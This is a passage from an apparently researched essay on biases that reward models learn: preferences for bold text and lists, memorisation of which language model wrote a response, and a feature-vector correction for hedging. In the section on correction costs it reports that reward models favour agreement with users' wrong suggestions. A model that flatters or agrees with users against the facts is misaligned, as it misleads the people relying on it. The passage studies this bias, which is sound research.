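A controlled experiment on formatting shows how easily comparisons can introduce a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example containing bold text or lists from a dataset of 71,600 comparisons. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rest, then repeated the training with a few added pairs in which only the preferred response used bold text or a list. They tested for bias with 200 pairs of responses that differed only in format.

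| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A hundred pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points. Although they were a tiny share of the dataset, they were the only pairs that contained lists, so no other pairs counteracted their effect. The base model could presumably already recognise a list, which would also have made the preference easy to learn from few examples.

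The comparisons caused these increases. The 57.5% preference for bold text without any added pairs is more likely to have been inherited from the base model, because the reward model's comparisons contained no bold text. The base model also used a lot of bold text and lists in its answers. But with 200 test pairs the margin of error is about seven points, so the result is barely distinguishable from 50%. The preference could also have come from the remaining comparisons, if they favoured some other sign of a well-organised answer. Training several base models on the same filtered data would show whether the preference depends on the base model.

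A reward model can learn to treat formatting as a sign of quality even from preference data that nobody deliberately biased. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of the others contained bold text. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 for another benchmark, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These differences don't prove that the judges cared about formatting, because better language models may simply use more of it, but a reward model can learn the association either way.

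### Recognising who wrote an answer

Reward models can also learn which language models people tend to prefer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this by training 25 reward models on different subsets of the same dataset, with each comparison included in the training data of 20 models. A comparison's memorisation score is the average probability that those 20 models give to the correct label, minus the average for the other five. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5.

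The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and which models wrote the responses in a pair was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. On new pairs, the reward models tended to favour responses from the language models that people usually liked. When someone preferred a response from a less popular language model, the reward models often predicted the choice correctly only if that pair had been in their training data.

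The reward models generally favoured longer and more complex responses on new pairs, and they memorised the exceptions. They therefore apply a preference for length too widely, whereas model identity also affects which individual choices they memorise.

The comparisons determine which language models a reward model favours, and the inherited features probably make each model's style easy to recognise. Verhoeven and colleagues can't measure how much the base model contributes, because they used only two sizes of Llama 3.2. They also describe their results as associations, not causes. They trained for three passes, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one, so a normal training run would probably memorise less. Repeating the experiment with another family of base models would show how much of the pattern is inherited. Leaving out every response from one language model would show whether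 the reward model scores an unfamiliar style fairly.

Removing one shortcut from the data doesn't prevent a reward model from learning another. In the other dataset, one language model wrote all the responses, so its identity couldn't serve as a shortcut, but memorisation was unusually high for people recruited in a second round that sought participants with less formal education.

### Correcting a bias and what it costs

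Adding ordinary comparisons is an expensive way to remove an inherited leaning, as the 100,000 needed for Gemma and Llama suggest. Fein and colleagues tried a much cheaper method that leaves the reward model's weights alone. They collected examples with and without a property, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answer, and took the difference between the average feature vectors. If p is that difference scaled to length 1, the corrected features are

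φ′ = φ − α(p · φ)p.

With α = 1, this removes everything the features contain along p, and the original head then computes the score.

The correction worked well for hedging. Before it, hedging a correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by between 9 and 31 points. Afterwards, the change ranged from a 2-point loss to a 4-point gain. The Ai2 model's accuracy on wordy solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. The five models' average RewardBench 2 score fell by less than a point.

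Most of the corrections used about 500 examples from each dataset. The researchers made the examples from templates or with a language model, so they needed no new human preferences. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same correction can help one reward model and harm another. In a test of whether reward models favour statements of high confidence only when the answer is right, applying the correction in full raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. The two models had the same training data, so the base model seems to affect how a bias is represented even when the preference comparisons cause it.

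Agreement with users was hard to correct. On one set of questions, removing the agreement direction cut the Qwen-based model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that this model had got wrong on its own, the share it got right after a correct suggestion fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction apparently also contained useful information about when to believe the user. Because of the entanglement described earlier, a single direction can't separate that information from the tendency to agree.

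Changing the training data also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues report that filtering out formatted responses discards many comparisons and weakens the reward model. They also tested a reward model that its developers had retrained to remove several other biases. Compared with the model it started from, it had a weaker preference for bold text (77.5% against 95.5%) but a stronger preference for lists (84.0% against 68.5%).

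If a hundred pairs can create a preference for lists, a similar number of tied pairs that differ only in formatting might remove such a preference. This requires knowing which property to vary, and *DynaCF* (2026) notes that many existing corrections rely on a list of shortcuts drawn up in advance. Nobody would have put love and freedom on such a list before the audits found the difference. Christian and colleagues leave targeted corrections for that difference to future work.

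### Whether inherited leanings can be useful defaults

Not every inherited leaning is a fault. A reward model has to give "love" and "freedom" some score, and even equal scores would imply a judgment about their worth. Inherited leanings towards clear writing and sound arguments are much of the reason a reward model can learn preferences from few labels. If a developer could remove everything that annotators had not labelled, the model would need far more labels.

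Training a policy against a reward model can also work better when the two share a lineage. In *RewardBench 2*'s experiments, the policy started as a Tulu model with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Training against each of nine reasonably accurate reward models built on Tulu raised the score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had higher benchmark scores than all nine, but training against them raised the policy's score only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

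This is weaker evidence for inherited defaults than it first appears, because Tulu and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama model, so the advantage must come from later tuning. The Llama-based reward models were also better at choosing among 16 responses from the same Tulu model. They seem to have been good at ranking responses but poorly suited to training this policy, and the experiments don't establish why.

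Sharing a background can also make a leaning stronger. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal trained policy gives each output a probability proportional to

(starting probability) · exp(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy is three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and the reward model's own leaning adds another factor of two. The trained policy will be six times as likely to answer "love". The penalty can't correct for this, because it pulls the policy towards a model with the same leaning.

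Whether a default is harmless also depends on who knows about it. Two reward models can have similar benchmark scores but reward different values, so a developer who chooses a base model for accuracy may choose its values without realising it. Because so many reward models start from Llama, many products could share the same leaning. A leaning is easier to defend as a default if developers have measured it, users would accept it when told, and a modest number of comparisons can change it. The agency and communion leanings have now been measured, but the one successful attempt to change them took about 100,000 comparisons.
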